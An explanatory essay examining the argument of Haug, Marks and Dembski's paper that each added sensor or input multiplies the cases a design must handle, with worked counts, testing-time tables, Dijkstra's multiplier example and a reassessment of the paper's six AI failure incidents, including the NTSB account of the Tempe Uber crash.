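# Why each added sensor or variable multiplies the cases a design must handle

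## What is the argument about added sensors?

Each added sensor that distinguishes two values doubles the number of cases a design must handle, because every existing case splits into two. A washing machine that senses only whether a load is light or heavy has two cases. Adding a sensor that distinguishes clear water from dirty water makes four: light with clear water, light with dirty water, heavy with clear water, and heavy with dirty water. A third sensor, which separates thin fabric from thick, would bring the number to eight, and a fourth would bring it to sixteen.

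Cases multiply in the same way in any system whose behaviour depends on several things at once, which limits how much of that behaviour anyone can check by trial. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) uses the washing machine example to argue that nobody can fully test a complex artificial intelligence (AI) system. The paper went online on 4 March 2021 and appeared in the May 2022 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics: Systems*, a peer-reviewed engineering journal. Samuel Haug and Robert Marks also explained the example to a general audience, with the engineer Justin Bui, in *Bad News for Artificial General Intelligence*, a Mind Matters podcast episode of 18 November 2021.

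### The terms, on the washing machine

An input is any variable that the system reads or that affects how well it works. For a washing machine, load weight is an input. So is the cloudiness of the water, which the machine can measure with a small underwater lamp and a nearby light detector, because dirtier water lets less light through. Room temperature and the choice of detergent are also inputs because they can change the result, even though the machine has no sensor for them.

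A level is one of the distinct values that an input can take, such as light or heavy. The designer chooses the levels and must eventually define them with numbers, such as the weight in kilograms at which a light load becomes a heavy one. A case, which Haug and colleagues call a contingency, is one combination of values for all the inputs and surrounding conditions that the design takes into account.

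On the podcast, Haug began with a washer that has two settings, a long wash and a short one. A heavy load needs the long wash, and so does a dirty one. His two rules combine as follows.

| Case | Wash length judged by weight alone | Wash length judged by cloudiness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Light load, clear water | Short | Short |
| Light load, dirty water | Short | Long |
| Heavy load, clear water | Long | Short |
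| Heavy load, dirty water | Long | Long |

The rules conflict in the two middle rows. A designer who has tried the weight and cloudiness sensors separately still does not know whether the machine will treat these loads properly, so the combinations need separate attention.

To judge any of the four results, the designer also needs a specification, a checkable statement of what the system must or must never do. "Washes well" is too vague to check, but "removes a standard test stain and finishes within ninety minutes" would serve. Haug and colleagues point out that designers normally settle such criteria before they start, then accept any design that meets them, even if a better one exists.

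Verification means showing, by test or proof, that a system meets its stated requirements. The most direct method is exhaustive testing, which means running the system on every case and checking each result. The two-sensor washer requires four test loads, and Haug considers the designer's job finished when the machine handles all four. If the machine fails on one, the designer adjusts the prototype and tries again. A careful designer would then repeat all four loads, because an adjustment that fixes the results for heavy, clear loads may worsen them for light, dirty ones.

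Even this test is complete only for the inputs the designer listed. Its four loads cover every combination of two inputs with two levels each, but they don't include a run in a hot laundry room. If the designer adds room temperature as a third input, with cold, medium and hot as its levels, the number of cases rises from four to twelve.

### The authors and their starting point

Haug, the first author, had recently graduated from Baylor University and was headed to medical school. Marks is an engineering professor at Baylor, and William Dembski holds doctorates in mathematics and philosophy. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence paid for part of the work. Marks directs the centre, which belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, according to Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks on The Laura Ingraham Show* (2023). Dembski is a fellow of both organisations,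 as his host said in a Mind Matters interview (2024).

Marks and Dembski are also openly sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match human cognitive ability across the board. In conversations that Mind Matters (2022) rebroadcast, Marks said that he had "little faith that AGI will ever be achieved" and called the growth of cases bad news for it. Dembski goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, where he argues that AGI is "inherently unattainable" on the ground that the human mind is not a mechanical device. Their scepticism doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can redo, but it helps explain why an article about washing machines and sensor counts has AGI in its title. The article links the two only through the premise that any AGI would have to be highly complex, and it gives no estimate of how many inputs an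 AGI would have.

Haug and colleagues started their model from the "fundamental matrix" in *The no free lunch theorems* (Ho, Zhao and Pepyne, 2003). In the washing-machine version, this is a table with one row for each case and one column for each possible performance pattern, which lists a success or failure for every case. The washer's table has four rows and sixteen columns, and only one column records success in every case.

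### The steps of the argument

Haug and colleagues do not number their steps, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. *The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs.* This is arithmetic: each two-level input doubles the count, so that twenty of them already give more than a million cases. It applies to interacting inputs, those whose effects depend on one another, so that a designer must consider their combinations.
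2. *Exhaustive verification must try each case.* This is true by definition and needs no evidence.
3. *Complex AI systems have very many inputs.* This is a claim about actual systems, and it needs evidence. The authors' example is a program that classifies images and takes every pixel as an input. A small picture, 100 pixels on a side, has 10,000 of them.
4. *So nobody can verify a complex AI system exhaustively.* This follows from the earlier steps, given some figure for how long one test takes and how much time is available.
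5. *Unexpected failures should become more numerous as inputs are added.* This does not follow from the count of cases, and it needs evidence of its own.

The article describes exponential growth as the worst case. Where inputs are independent, so that a designer can judge their effects one at a time, the number of things to check grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The authors expect most real systems to fall somewhere between these extremes. They do not recommend exhaustive testing for anything large. Marks said on the podcast that trying every possible image would probably not be wise, and the article proposes expert knowledge, well-chosen tests and loosely connected designs as remedies.

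The fourth step is sound, but it rules out only one method of verification, and the definition above includes another, proof. In describing a later research project on the same problem, Marks and Diaz write that "absolute guarantees are not possible" for AI systems. They suggest borrowing standards from the law instead, with assurance "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a self-driving car and a "preponderance of evidence" for a voice assistant that answers household questions. Grading the assurance by the harm at stake is sensible whether or not one accepts the argument. But a count of cases cannot establish that no guarantee is possible.

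### Do more cases mean more failures?

The fifth step, from more cases to more failures, is the main practical concern and has the weakest support. In Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity*, a partial transcript of the podcast, Marks moves straight from one claim to the other, saying that as complexity increases linearly, the ways in which things can go wrong increase exponentially. But each case is only an opportunity for failure, and the number of cases does not determine how many fail. If one case in a hundred failed regardless of the system's size, a washer with a million cases would fail in ten thousand of them, and the step would hold, but if a sound rule covered all million, none would fail. The step therefore assumes that the share of failing cases does not shrink as fast as the total grows, which counting the cases cannot show. *Iron Law of Complexity* says only that undesirable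 cases "can be expected" to increase along with the inputs, and it does not derive the increase.

The paper lists six incidents. In 2011 IBM's question-answering program Watson, playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "What are the 20's?" immediately after the quizmaster had ruled the same answer wrong for a human opponent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, unable to select a move in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, picked one at random, and Kasparov took it for a sign of deep intelligence. A neural network that was supposed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, because all its wolf pictures contained snow, and it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Self-driving cars have classified plastic bags as rocks or deer. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported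 incoming American missiles when its satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the alarm and did not act on it.

These incidents show that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, but not that failures multiply with inputs. The paper includes them because they were failures, and it doesn't report how many inputs each system had or how often it worked as intended. The one narrow system it mentions for contrast is the Israeli anti-radar missile Harpy, which it describes as having worked without flaw, but one example is too few for a comparison.

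The paper's own classification of the six incidents raises a further difficulty. It distinguishes cases that a designer has listed but not yet tested from conditions that the designer never listed, whether through oversight or ignorance. Four of the incidents involved unlisted conditions: Watson, the plastic bags, the Uber car and Oko. Watson's programmers had not provided for an answer that was already known to be wrong. According to the accident investigators, the Uber design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A designer could test every case on the list and still miss such a failure, because the condition that mattered was not on it. Fixing the omission makes the testing problem worse, since the new variable multiplies the whole list by its number of levels. But the original mistake was an incomplete list, which can happen even when there are only a few cases.

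### Dijkstra's multiplier

The first four steps are much older than current AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a version of them for a piece of hardware with only two numbers as inputs. The technological university in Eindhoven, where he worked, had acquired a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. The naive answer is to try every possible multiplication, since there are finitely many.

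Each of the two integers can take 2²⁷ values, or about 134 million, so there are 2²⁷ × 2²⁷ = 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, roughly 18 million billion. The total is the same whether the circuit is counted as having two inputs with 134 million levels each or 54 inputs with two levels each. Dijkstra put the time for one multiplication at "some tens of microseconds" and the time for all of them at more than 10,000 years. This is consistent with a time of 20 microseconds each, which gives a total of about 11,400 years. His estimate reflects the hardware of his time. A device that could perform and check a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but each further binary digit in both integers would multiply that time by four.

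Dijkstra then considered why anyone should want all the cases to be right. In its whole working life the circuit will carry out only a negligible fraction of the multiplications it could do. The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer who writes "the product of *a* and *b*" does not want to think about particular values, and the price of that convenience is that the circuit must be reliable for every pair. Testing a sample does not meet this demand, in his view, because whole classes of critical multiplications may remain untried. Hence his well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. (For a washer with four cases it can show their absence, relative to the list. The remark applies where the cases outrun the time available.)

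Dijkstra drew a conclusion about method from the same arithmetic that led Haug and colleagues to their warning about AGI. He argued that no one can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, an object known only by its inputs and outputs. He wanted programmers to reason from a program's internal structure instead, and to write programs whose structure makes such reasoning possible.

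He also argued, without counting cases, that we should expect more errors in larger systems. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly *p* to the power *N*. With a hundred components, each 99 per cent likely to be correct, that chance is about 37 per cent. This comes closer to supporting the fifth step than anything in the washing-machine example, but it depends on the number of components that must be correct, and the formula assumes that errors in different components are independent.

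## How fast do the cases multiply?

The number of cases is the product of the numbers of levels. To see why, suppose a designer has listed *N* cases and then adds an input with *s* levels. Each case on the list can occur with the new input at any of its levels, so it splits into *s* cases, and the list grows to *N* × *s*. A machine with no inputs has a single case. Adding inputs one at a time from there gives the product rule:

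number of cases = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the number of levels of the first input, *s*₂ that of the second, and so on. When all *n* inputs have two levels, the product is 2ⁿ, so the washer's series of 2, 4, 8 and 16 cases reaches 1,024 at ten inputs. In the Mind Matters podcast, Haug went from two sensors to twenty, which gives a washer with on-off sensors 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. He called this "just incredible" for a system that is still very simple. If the twenty inputs were independent, each could be checked separately at its two levels, for a total of 40 checks.

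### Inputs with more than two levels

The levels still multiply when inputs have different numbers of them, and when the machine has no sensor for some inputs. A washer that distinguishes four load weights and two cloudiness readings, and must work at three room temperatures and with five detergents, has 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 cases. It can sense only the eight combinations of weight and cloudiness, and each of those covers fifteen combinations of temperature and detergent that its sensors can't distinguish. Haug and colleagues give a larger example, with five sensors and five environmental conditions at five levels each. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cases, and an eleventh input with five levels would bring the total to nearly 49 million.

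Unlike systems can be compared by the number of two-level inputs that would produce the same number of cases. A four-level input is equivalent to two of them, because 4 = 2 × 2. A five-level input is equivalent to about 2.3, and a ten-level input to about 3.3. These figures are the base-2 logarithms of the numbers of levels, so combining inputs multiplies their levels but adds these figures. The 120-case washer is therefore equivalent to just under seven two-level inputs, and the example with nearly ten million cases to about 23.

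Adding inputs usually raises the number of cases faster than dividing the existing ones more finely. Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*, considers a program of ten processes that run side by side, each with ten possible states. The program has 10¹⁰ states, or ten billion. Giving each process twenty states would multiply that total by about a thousand, to 20¹⁰, while having twenty processes with ten states each would multiply it by ten billion, to 10²⁰. Inputs with only two levels are an exception, because doubling their levels has the same effect as doubling their number. For example, 20 sensors with four levels each and 40 sensors with two levels each both give 2⁴⁰ cases.

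Ordinary software reaches large counts with few inputs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted the configurations in which an Android phone app might have to run. They used nine settings, such as the type of keyboard and the orientation of the screen, with three to five levels each:

3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 172,800

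Each of the nine settings has "undefined" as one of its levels. If a developer had good reason to ignore that level everywhere, the count would fall to 10,368, about a seventeenth of the original. The total depends heavily on how the designer defines the levels, because small changes to each setting multiply together.

In a second example from the handbook, a program decides whether to admit someone to a building using the day of the week, the time of day in minutes and three yes-or-no facts about the person. The time runs from 0 to 1440, so that single input multiplies the number of cases by 1,441, for a total of 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 × 1,441 = 80,696. Kuhn and his co-authors reduced this to 448 cases by choosing eight times to represent the whole day, most of them within a minute of 9 a.m. or 5 p.m., when the rules change.

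The product also includes combinations that cannot occur. statecharts.dev's *State Machine*, a web page for programmers, describes a form field that is valid or invalid. Making the field enabled or disabled as well gives four states, and recording whether the user has changed it gives eight. If a field the user has not changed should never count as invalid, two of the eight states disappear, one enabled and one disabled, and six remain. The product is exact only if every level of each input can occur with every combination of the others; otherwise it is an upper limit.

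### Patterns of success and failure

Haug and colleagues also calculate the number of performance patterns, which is far larger than the number of cases. The two-sensor washer has 16 patterns because each of its four cases can end in success or failure, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A washer with 20 two-level sensors has 1,048,576 cases and therefore 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ patterns, a number with 315,653 digits.

The paper calls these patterns "possible designs", but notes that several designs can share one pattern. Under Haug's rules, a washer that goes by weight alone fails only on light, dirty loads, and one that goes by cloudiness alone fails only on heavy, clear ones. These are two of the sixteen patterns. A washer that runs long whenever the load is heavy or the water is cloudy succeeds in all four cases. If the specification requires only clean clothes, a washer that always runs long also succeeds in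 all four, so two different machines have the same pattern.

A tester needs only one test per case to find the pattern that describes the washer, however many patterns there are. Before the first load, any of the sixteen patterns might be the right one. The first result rules out half of them, leaving eight, and the next three reduce these to four, two and one. In the same way, 1,048,576 tests would be enough to identify the pattern of a twenty-sensor washer.

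Marking the results in more detail increases the number of patterns, but the tester still runs only four loads. If the tester grades each wash from one to ten, the two-sensor washer has 10⁴ = 10,000 patterns. If the tester records separately whether the clothes came out clean and whether the wash was fast enough, each case has four possible outcomes and there are 4⁴ = 256 patterns. Adding the three room temperatures, by contrast, raises the number of loads to twelve and, with pass-or-fail marking, the number of patterns to 2¹² = 4,096. In another of the paper's examples, two sensors and three environmental conditions, each with two levels, give 4,294,967,296 patterns, but a tester could find which one applies with 32 washes.

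Real machines follow rules, and one rule governs many cases at once. A washer that allows enough time for one heavy load will probably allow enough for most others. The number of patterns therefore also does not measure how unlikely a good design is. If all patterns were equally probable, each case would be like a fair coin toss, and a typical twenty-sensor washer would fail in about half a million cases. Haug and colleagues reject that assumption for their table, although they modelled the table on the no free lunch theorems, which do use it. The count for twenty sensors is correct, but it has little bearing on the cost of testing or the chance of failure.

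### Counting images

The largest number of cases in the paper comes from its image classifier, which takes in pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, or 10,000 inputs. Haug and colleagues allow each pixel 256 shades in each of three colours, which they count as 256 × 3 = 768 levels. This gives 768¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴, which Haug rounded to 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ on the podcast.

The paper's figure of 768 is too low because it adds 256 + 256 + 256, which would be correct for a pixel that could show red, green or blue but never a mixture. An ordinary 24-bit colour pixel stores amounts of red, green and blue, each of which can take 256 values. Any red can occur with any green and any blue, so the product rule applies within the pixel too and gives 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 levels.

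With the correct number of levels, the count is 16,777,216¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁷²²⁴⁷. The published figure has fewer than half as many digits, but the error doesn't change the conclusion that nobody could try every image. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ images. Haug and colleagues compare their figure with the number of atoms in the known universe, which they put at about 10⁸⁰, but even twelve colour pixels have more possible colourings than that.

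They also say the count is overstated in another sense. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, like television static, and a program that tells wolves from dogs is unlikely to be given them. They suggest counting only images that fit into a PNG file below some chosen size. PNG, a common picture format, shrinks images with regular patterns without losing detail, but it can't shrink noise much.

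The suggestion does not include a specific size limit, but a rough calculation shows how much it would help. The uncompressed picture takes 30,000 bytes with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ different images. There are at most about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different files of up to 10,000 bytes, so a limit at that size would exclude all but a tiny fraction of the images. A limit of 1,000 bytes would leave at most about 10²⁴⁰⁸. The true numbers are lower, since most sequences of bytes are not valid PNG files, but even the tighter limit leaves too many images to test. Pictures that are blank except for one row of 100 black or white pixels compress very well, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of those.

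### How long would it take to test every case?

How many cases are too many depends on how long each test takes. The table shows the time needed to test every case of a system with two-level inputs, running the tests back to back. A real wash might take an hour, and a simple computer simulation of one might take a millisecond. A very fast device might perform one simple operation per nanosecond.

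| Two-level inputs | Cases | One hour per test | One millisecond per test | One nanosecond per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 43 days | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | 120 years | 17 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 122,000 years | 12 days | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 125 million years | 35 years | 18 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 128 billion years | 36,000 years | 13 days |
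| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 585 million years | 585 years |

A person running real loads could not test every case for the twenty-sensor washer, but a simulation could run them all in minutes. Haug's million cases are therefore not an obstacle in themselves, though the simulated results are only as good as the simulation. In a year, a tester could cover every combination of 13 two-level inputs at an hour per test, 34 at a millisecond and 54 at a nanosecond.

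Testing a thousand times faster lets a laboratory cover only about ten more two-level inputs in the same time, because ten more inputs multiply the number of cases by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Running tests side by side has the same effect. With a thousand washing machines, a laboratory could finish the twenty-sensor list in about 44 days, roughly the time one machine needs for ten sensors. If each input had ten levels, the same speedup would cover only three more.

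For systems with other numbers of levels, converting to two-level inputs shows which part of the table applies. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) describe a process-control system with twenty sensors at ten levels each in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a magazine article with the same title as the later handbook. The system has 10²⁰ cases, equivalent to about 66 two-level inputs, and they estimate that testing them all would take billions of years. The tests would take about 3.2 billion years at one millisecond each, or about 3,200 years at one nanosecond each.

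Some real systems are small enough to test exhaustively. The same article describes a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has seven inputs with two levels, two with three, one with four and two with ten, which gives 2⁷ × 3² × 4 × 10² = 460,800 cases. The researchers generated and ran a selection of 17,000 tests in a few minutes. At that pace, the full list would have taken about 27 times as long, or a few hours at most. The Android app has fewer than half as many cases, but Kuhn and his co-authors assumed in the handbook that each configuration would need fifteen minutes, partly because people would have to run the tests and check the results. Testing every configuration would therefore take one tester 43,200 hours, or about 24 years of work, and cost more than $3 million.

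A test also takes longer than the run itself if somebody has to judge the result. Even if each wash finished instantly, a person who needed one minute to inspect each load would take nearly ten years of full-time work to test the twenty-sensor washer. Kuhn and colleagues note more generally that a thousand test inputs are of little use if nobody can determine what the correct outputs should be. A computer can judge the results quickly when the specification is precise enough to program, as it is for arithmetic.

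*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) examines the built-in functions of a programming language, such as the exponential. It treats testing every possible input as feasible for a function of one 32-bit number, but out of reach in practice for a function of two. The 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion finite numbers, which would take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. Two 32-bit inputs give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, which would take about 580 years at the same rate. That is nearly as many cases as in the bottom row of the table, though the function has only two inputs. Two 64-bit inputs would give about 10³⁸ cases and take more than 10²¹ years.

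### Histories of readings

In all these counts, a case is one value for each input at one moment. Many systems also respond to what happened earlier. A washer might compare the water's current cloudiness with the previous reading to judge whether the rinse is still removing dirt. It should then respond to clear water one way if the water was dirty a minute ago and another way if it was clear all along. Because the earlier reading affects what the machine should do, it counts as an input and multiplies the cases like any other.

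If a system has *m* cases at each reading and its behaviour depends on the last *k* readings, there are *m*ᵏ histories to consider. The two-sensor washer has four cases, so it has 4³ = 64 histories of three readings. A washer with twenty two-level sensors that used the last ten readings would have (2²⁰)¹⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ histories, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years, although a simulation could test every snapshot of the same twenty sensors in 17 minutes. The number of possible prompts to a language model grows with length in the same way.

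Limits on how the readings can change reduce the total. If a tester looks only at pairs of successive readings, the twenty-sensor washer has 2⁴⁰ pairs, about 1.1 trillion. If just one sensor can change at a time, each of the 2²⁰ cases can change to only twenty others, which makes 20 × 2²⁰ changes, or about 21 million. statecharts.dev counts the changes of its form field the same way and finds eight among the four states.

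The order of events can matter even when each event happens only once. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs only when someone connects device A while device B is already connected. Ten devices can be connected in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. The number of orders grows faster than doubling, because an eleventh device multiplies it by eleven and a twelfth by twelve. The handbook also describes a real system in which testers had to start a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five peripherals. These eight steps have 40,320 possible orders. Many were redundant or impossible, such as running the scan before opening the application, but about 7,000 remained, far too many to test by plugging in cables by hand.

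Each decision inside a program also adds to the history. A sequence of *n* if-statements, each of which sends the program one of two ways, can produce 2ⁿ paths. According to the handbook, 270 of them may be enough to give more paths than there are atoms in the universe. If a loop can repeat any number of times, there is no limit to the number of paths, so a tester could never try them all, however fast the tests ran.

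A real machine has finite memory, however, which limits how many histories it can distinguish. Tripakis counts the states of a digital circuit by its flip-flops, each of which stores one binary digit. Ten flip-flops have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which verification software can handle easily. The fastest memory in one core of an Intel Core i7 processor holds about 64,000 bytes, so it has about 2⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰ states. A washer that stored only the number of dirty readings among the last ten would need eleven values for this part of its memory, although ten readings can occur in 1,024 different sequences. Its later behaviour could not depend on which sequence had produced the number.

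## Would a system with fewer sensors have fewer ways to fail?

Removing a sensor reduces the number of cases a machine can distinguish, but the same range of cases still occurs. A washer without a cloudiness sensor washes a light, dirty load exactly as it washes a light, clean one, and it cannot detect when the clothes come out stained.

The product rule leads to the same conclusion, because Haug and colleagues apply it to surrounding conditions as well as sensors. If a designer removes the cloudiness sensor, cloudiness becomes a surrounding condition, like room temperature, and its two levels still count in the product. The washer therefore still has four cases with one sensor instead of two. The count falls to two only if the designer forgets that water can be dirty. A tester using that shorter list may try one light load and one heavy load, both clean, and pass a machine that fails on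 a dirty one.

### What a sensor makes possible

Suppose the specification calls for a short wash for light loads with clear water, because the owner wants them back quickly, and a long wash for the other three kinds of load. A washer that senses only weight can follow any of four rules, since its designer can assign either wash to light loads and either wash to heavy ones. None of these rules is always right, because light loads need a short wash when the water is clear and a long one when it is dirty. A washer with both sensors can follow any of 2⁴ = 16 rules, one of which is right in all four cases.

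The sixteen rules include the original four, because the designer can program the machine to ignore the new sensor's reading. As long as the new sensor works, adding it can't make the best available rule worse, but the designer still has to find that rule. A rule picked by tossing coins would get two of the four cases wrong on average with either washer, so the extra sensor doesn't change the expected number of failures for a random design. It does give a careful designer the chance to get all four cases right.

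The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general treatment of this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety concerns a controller that has to keep an outcome steady against disturbances. Ashby drew up a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

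number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, there must be at least four different outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can account for at most three of the twelve disturbances. A controller would need twelve responses to produce the same outcome every time.

The washer can manage with fewer responses than kinds of load, because a long wash deals with three of the four kinds, so "clean clothes" appears several times in the same column. The number of responses a machine needs depends on how many different treatments its cases require, which may be far smaller than the number of cases. Ashby also pointed out that a controller's information limits how well it can regulate. A washer with a hundred programmes and no sensors would have no basis for selecting one.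 Adding a sensor helps when it separates cases that need different treatment.

### When removing inputs helps

An irrelevant input offers no such benefit, and it can harm a system that learns its rules from examples. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that sorted online discussion posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. Its inputs were the words in each post, including authors' names and other header information that happened to differ between the two groups. The program correctly sorted 94.0 per cent of the test posts, but only 57.3 per cent of a fresh collection of web pages about the same two subjects, with 819 pages on each, which is not much better than guessing.

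The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version. It did slightly worse on the posts, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. They also asked people without training in machine learning to improve the original program by marking which of the words that had most influenced its answers seemed irrelevant. Over three rounds, which took just under eleven minutes in all, these people removed about 200 words when the examples they saw were chosen by the more effective of two methods. The resulting programs did much better on the web pages.

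In this experiment, a system with fewer inputs failed less often, but the volunteers' choice of which words to remove explains the improvement better than the smaller number of combinations does. Deleting 200 words at random would have shortened the list just as much, but there is no reason to expect a similar improvement. The test scores were also misleading, because a developer who trusted the scores on the posts would have picked the worse program.

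### The six failures again

Haug and colleagues call a listed but untested case a "known unknown". They call an unlisted condition an "overlooked known" if it was missed through oversight and an "unanticipated unknown" if it was missed through ignorance. The right-hand column of the table gives the condition or error behind each failure.

| Failure | Category in the paper | Condition or error |
|---|---|---|
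| Watson's repeated answer | Overlooked known | An opponent had already given the answer |
| Deep Blue's odd move | Known unknown | A programming bug |
| Husky taken for a wolf | Known unknown | A husky in snow |
| Plastic bags taken for rocks or deer | Overlooked known | A plastic bag on or above the road |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Overlooked known | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
| Oko missile alarm | Unanticipated unknown | Sunlight reflected off clouds |

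Watson failed because it lacked an input. According to press reports of the contest, it received the clues as text and could not hear the other players. Telling the program which answers the quizmaster had rejected would have multiplied the cases it had to handle, but one rule, to discard every rejected answer, would have covered them all. In Mind Matters' *When AI Fails, the Results Are Sometimes Amusing. Sometimes Not*, Marks himself calls it an obvious thing the programmers could have put into the software.

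The plastic bags and the Oko alarm fit a list of perception failures in the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's lecture slides, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025). The list includes novel objects, novel imaging conditions and insufficient sensors. A bag is a novel object to a program that has learned only about rocks, deer and other familiar hazards. On the Mind Matters podcast, Justin Bui described a similar mistake by a small neural network he had built to distinguish cats from dogs. It was right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but when he gave it a picture of a kumquat, it classified the fruit as a dog.

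For Oko, the new condition was the angle of sunlight on high clouds. According to histories of the incident, Soviet engineers dealt with it by checking the satellites' signals against those of another satellite in a different orbit. This added a source of readings and made the system larger. Petrov had reasoned similarly on the night of the alarm, when ground radar showed no missiles.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gives a different account of the random move in Foo's radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). He says it came near the end of the first game, when the computer was already losing. A bug made the program abandon the move it had been calculating and play a very bad one, and IBM's team then resigned. According to The Conversation, the team fixed the bug before the second game. Haug and colleagues quote an expert who praised the move as "defending while ahead",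 but Deep Blue was behind at the time, so the expert must have meant a different move.

Campbell's theory is that the odd move led Kasparov to overestimate the machine and resign the second game when he could have drawn it. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov rejects this and was unsettled by a very strong move in the second game. Either way, the number of sensors is irrelevant, because the program already had the complete board position. Of the six failures, this is the most plausible candidate for a rare combination, since a chess program can meet very many positions. But Campbell does not explain what triggered the bug, so we cannot tell from his account whether it took an unusual position.

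The husky misclassified as a wolf came from a deliberate experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked twenty training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features that a ready-made neural network extracted from these pictures. On sixty further pictures, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Ribeiro and colleagues "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people could detect the flaw. Haug and colleagues, citing a TEDx talk, describe the misclassification as an error that surprised the programmers.

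The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow. The researchers then showed the same answers with an explanation of which parts of each picture had produced them. This time, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small.

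Haug and colleagues connect this failure with the impossibility of testing every image. But two inputs are enough to describe it, the animal (wolf or husky) and the background (snow or no snow). The training pictures covered two of the four combinations, and the classifier failed on the other two. A tester who listed the background as an input could have found the problem with four pictures. The hard part was thinking of the background, and counting pixels would not have helped with that.

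### The Tempe crash

Haug and colleagues cite the Uber crash as evidence against closely connected sensors. They write that the car killed Elaine Herzberg "because of a clash between three sensors", namely radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a camera. Their source is an NPR story, which KPBS (2019) also carried. The story describes the car's design, which used "a fusion" of the three systems to detect objects and determine their paths, but it does not mention a clash.

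The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what the car's software did in the last seconds. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
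| 4.2 | Vehicle (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (from lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown (from lidar) | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (from lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (from lidar) | In the car's lane |

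Each time the software changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting a new path, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Only the first change was between two sensors, from radar to lidar. In all the later changes, the software reclassified lidar data. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. The investigators' table shows at most one conflict among the three sensors, more than five seconds before the impact.

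Uber had not designed its software to account for jaywalkers, but the software could predict from a person's movement that they would cross mid-block if it had classified them as a pedestrian for long enough. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then the permitted braking force could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car began to slow gradually and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

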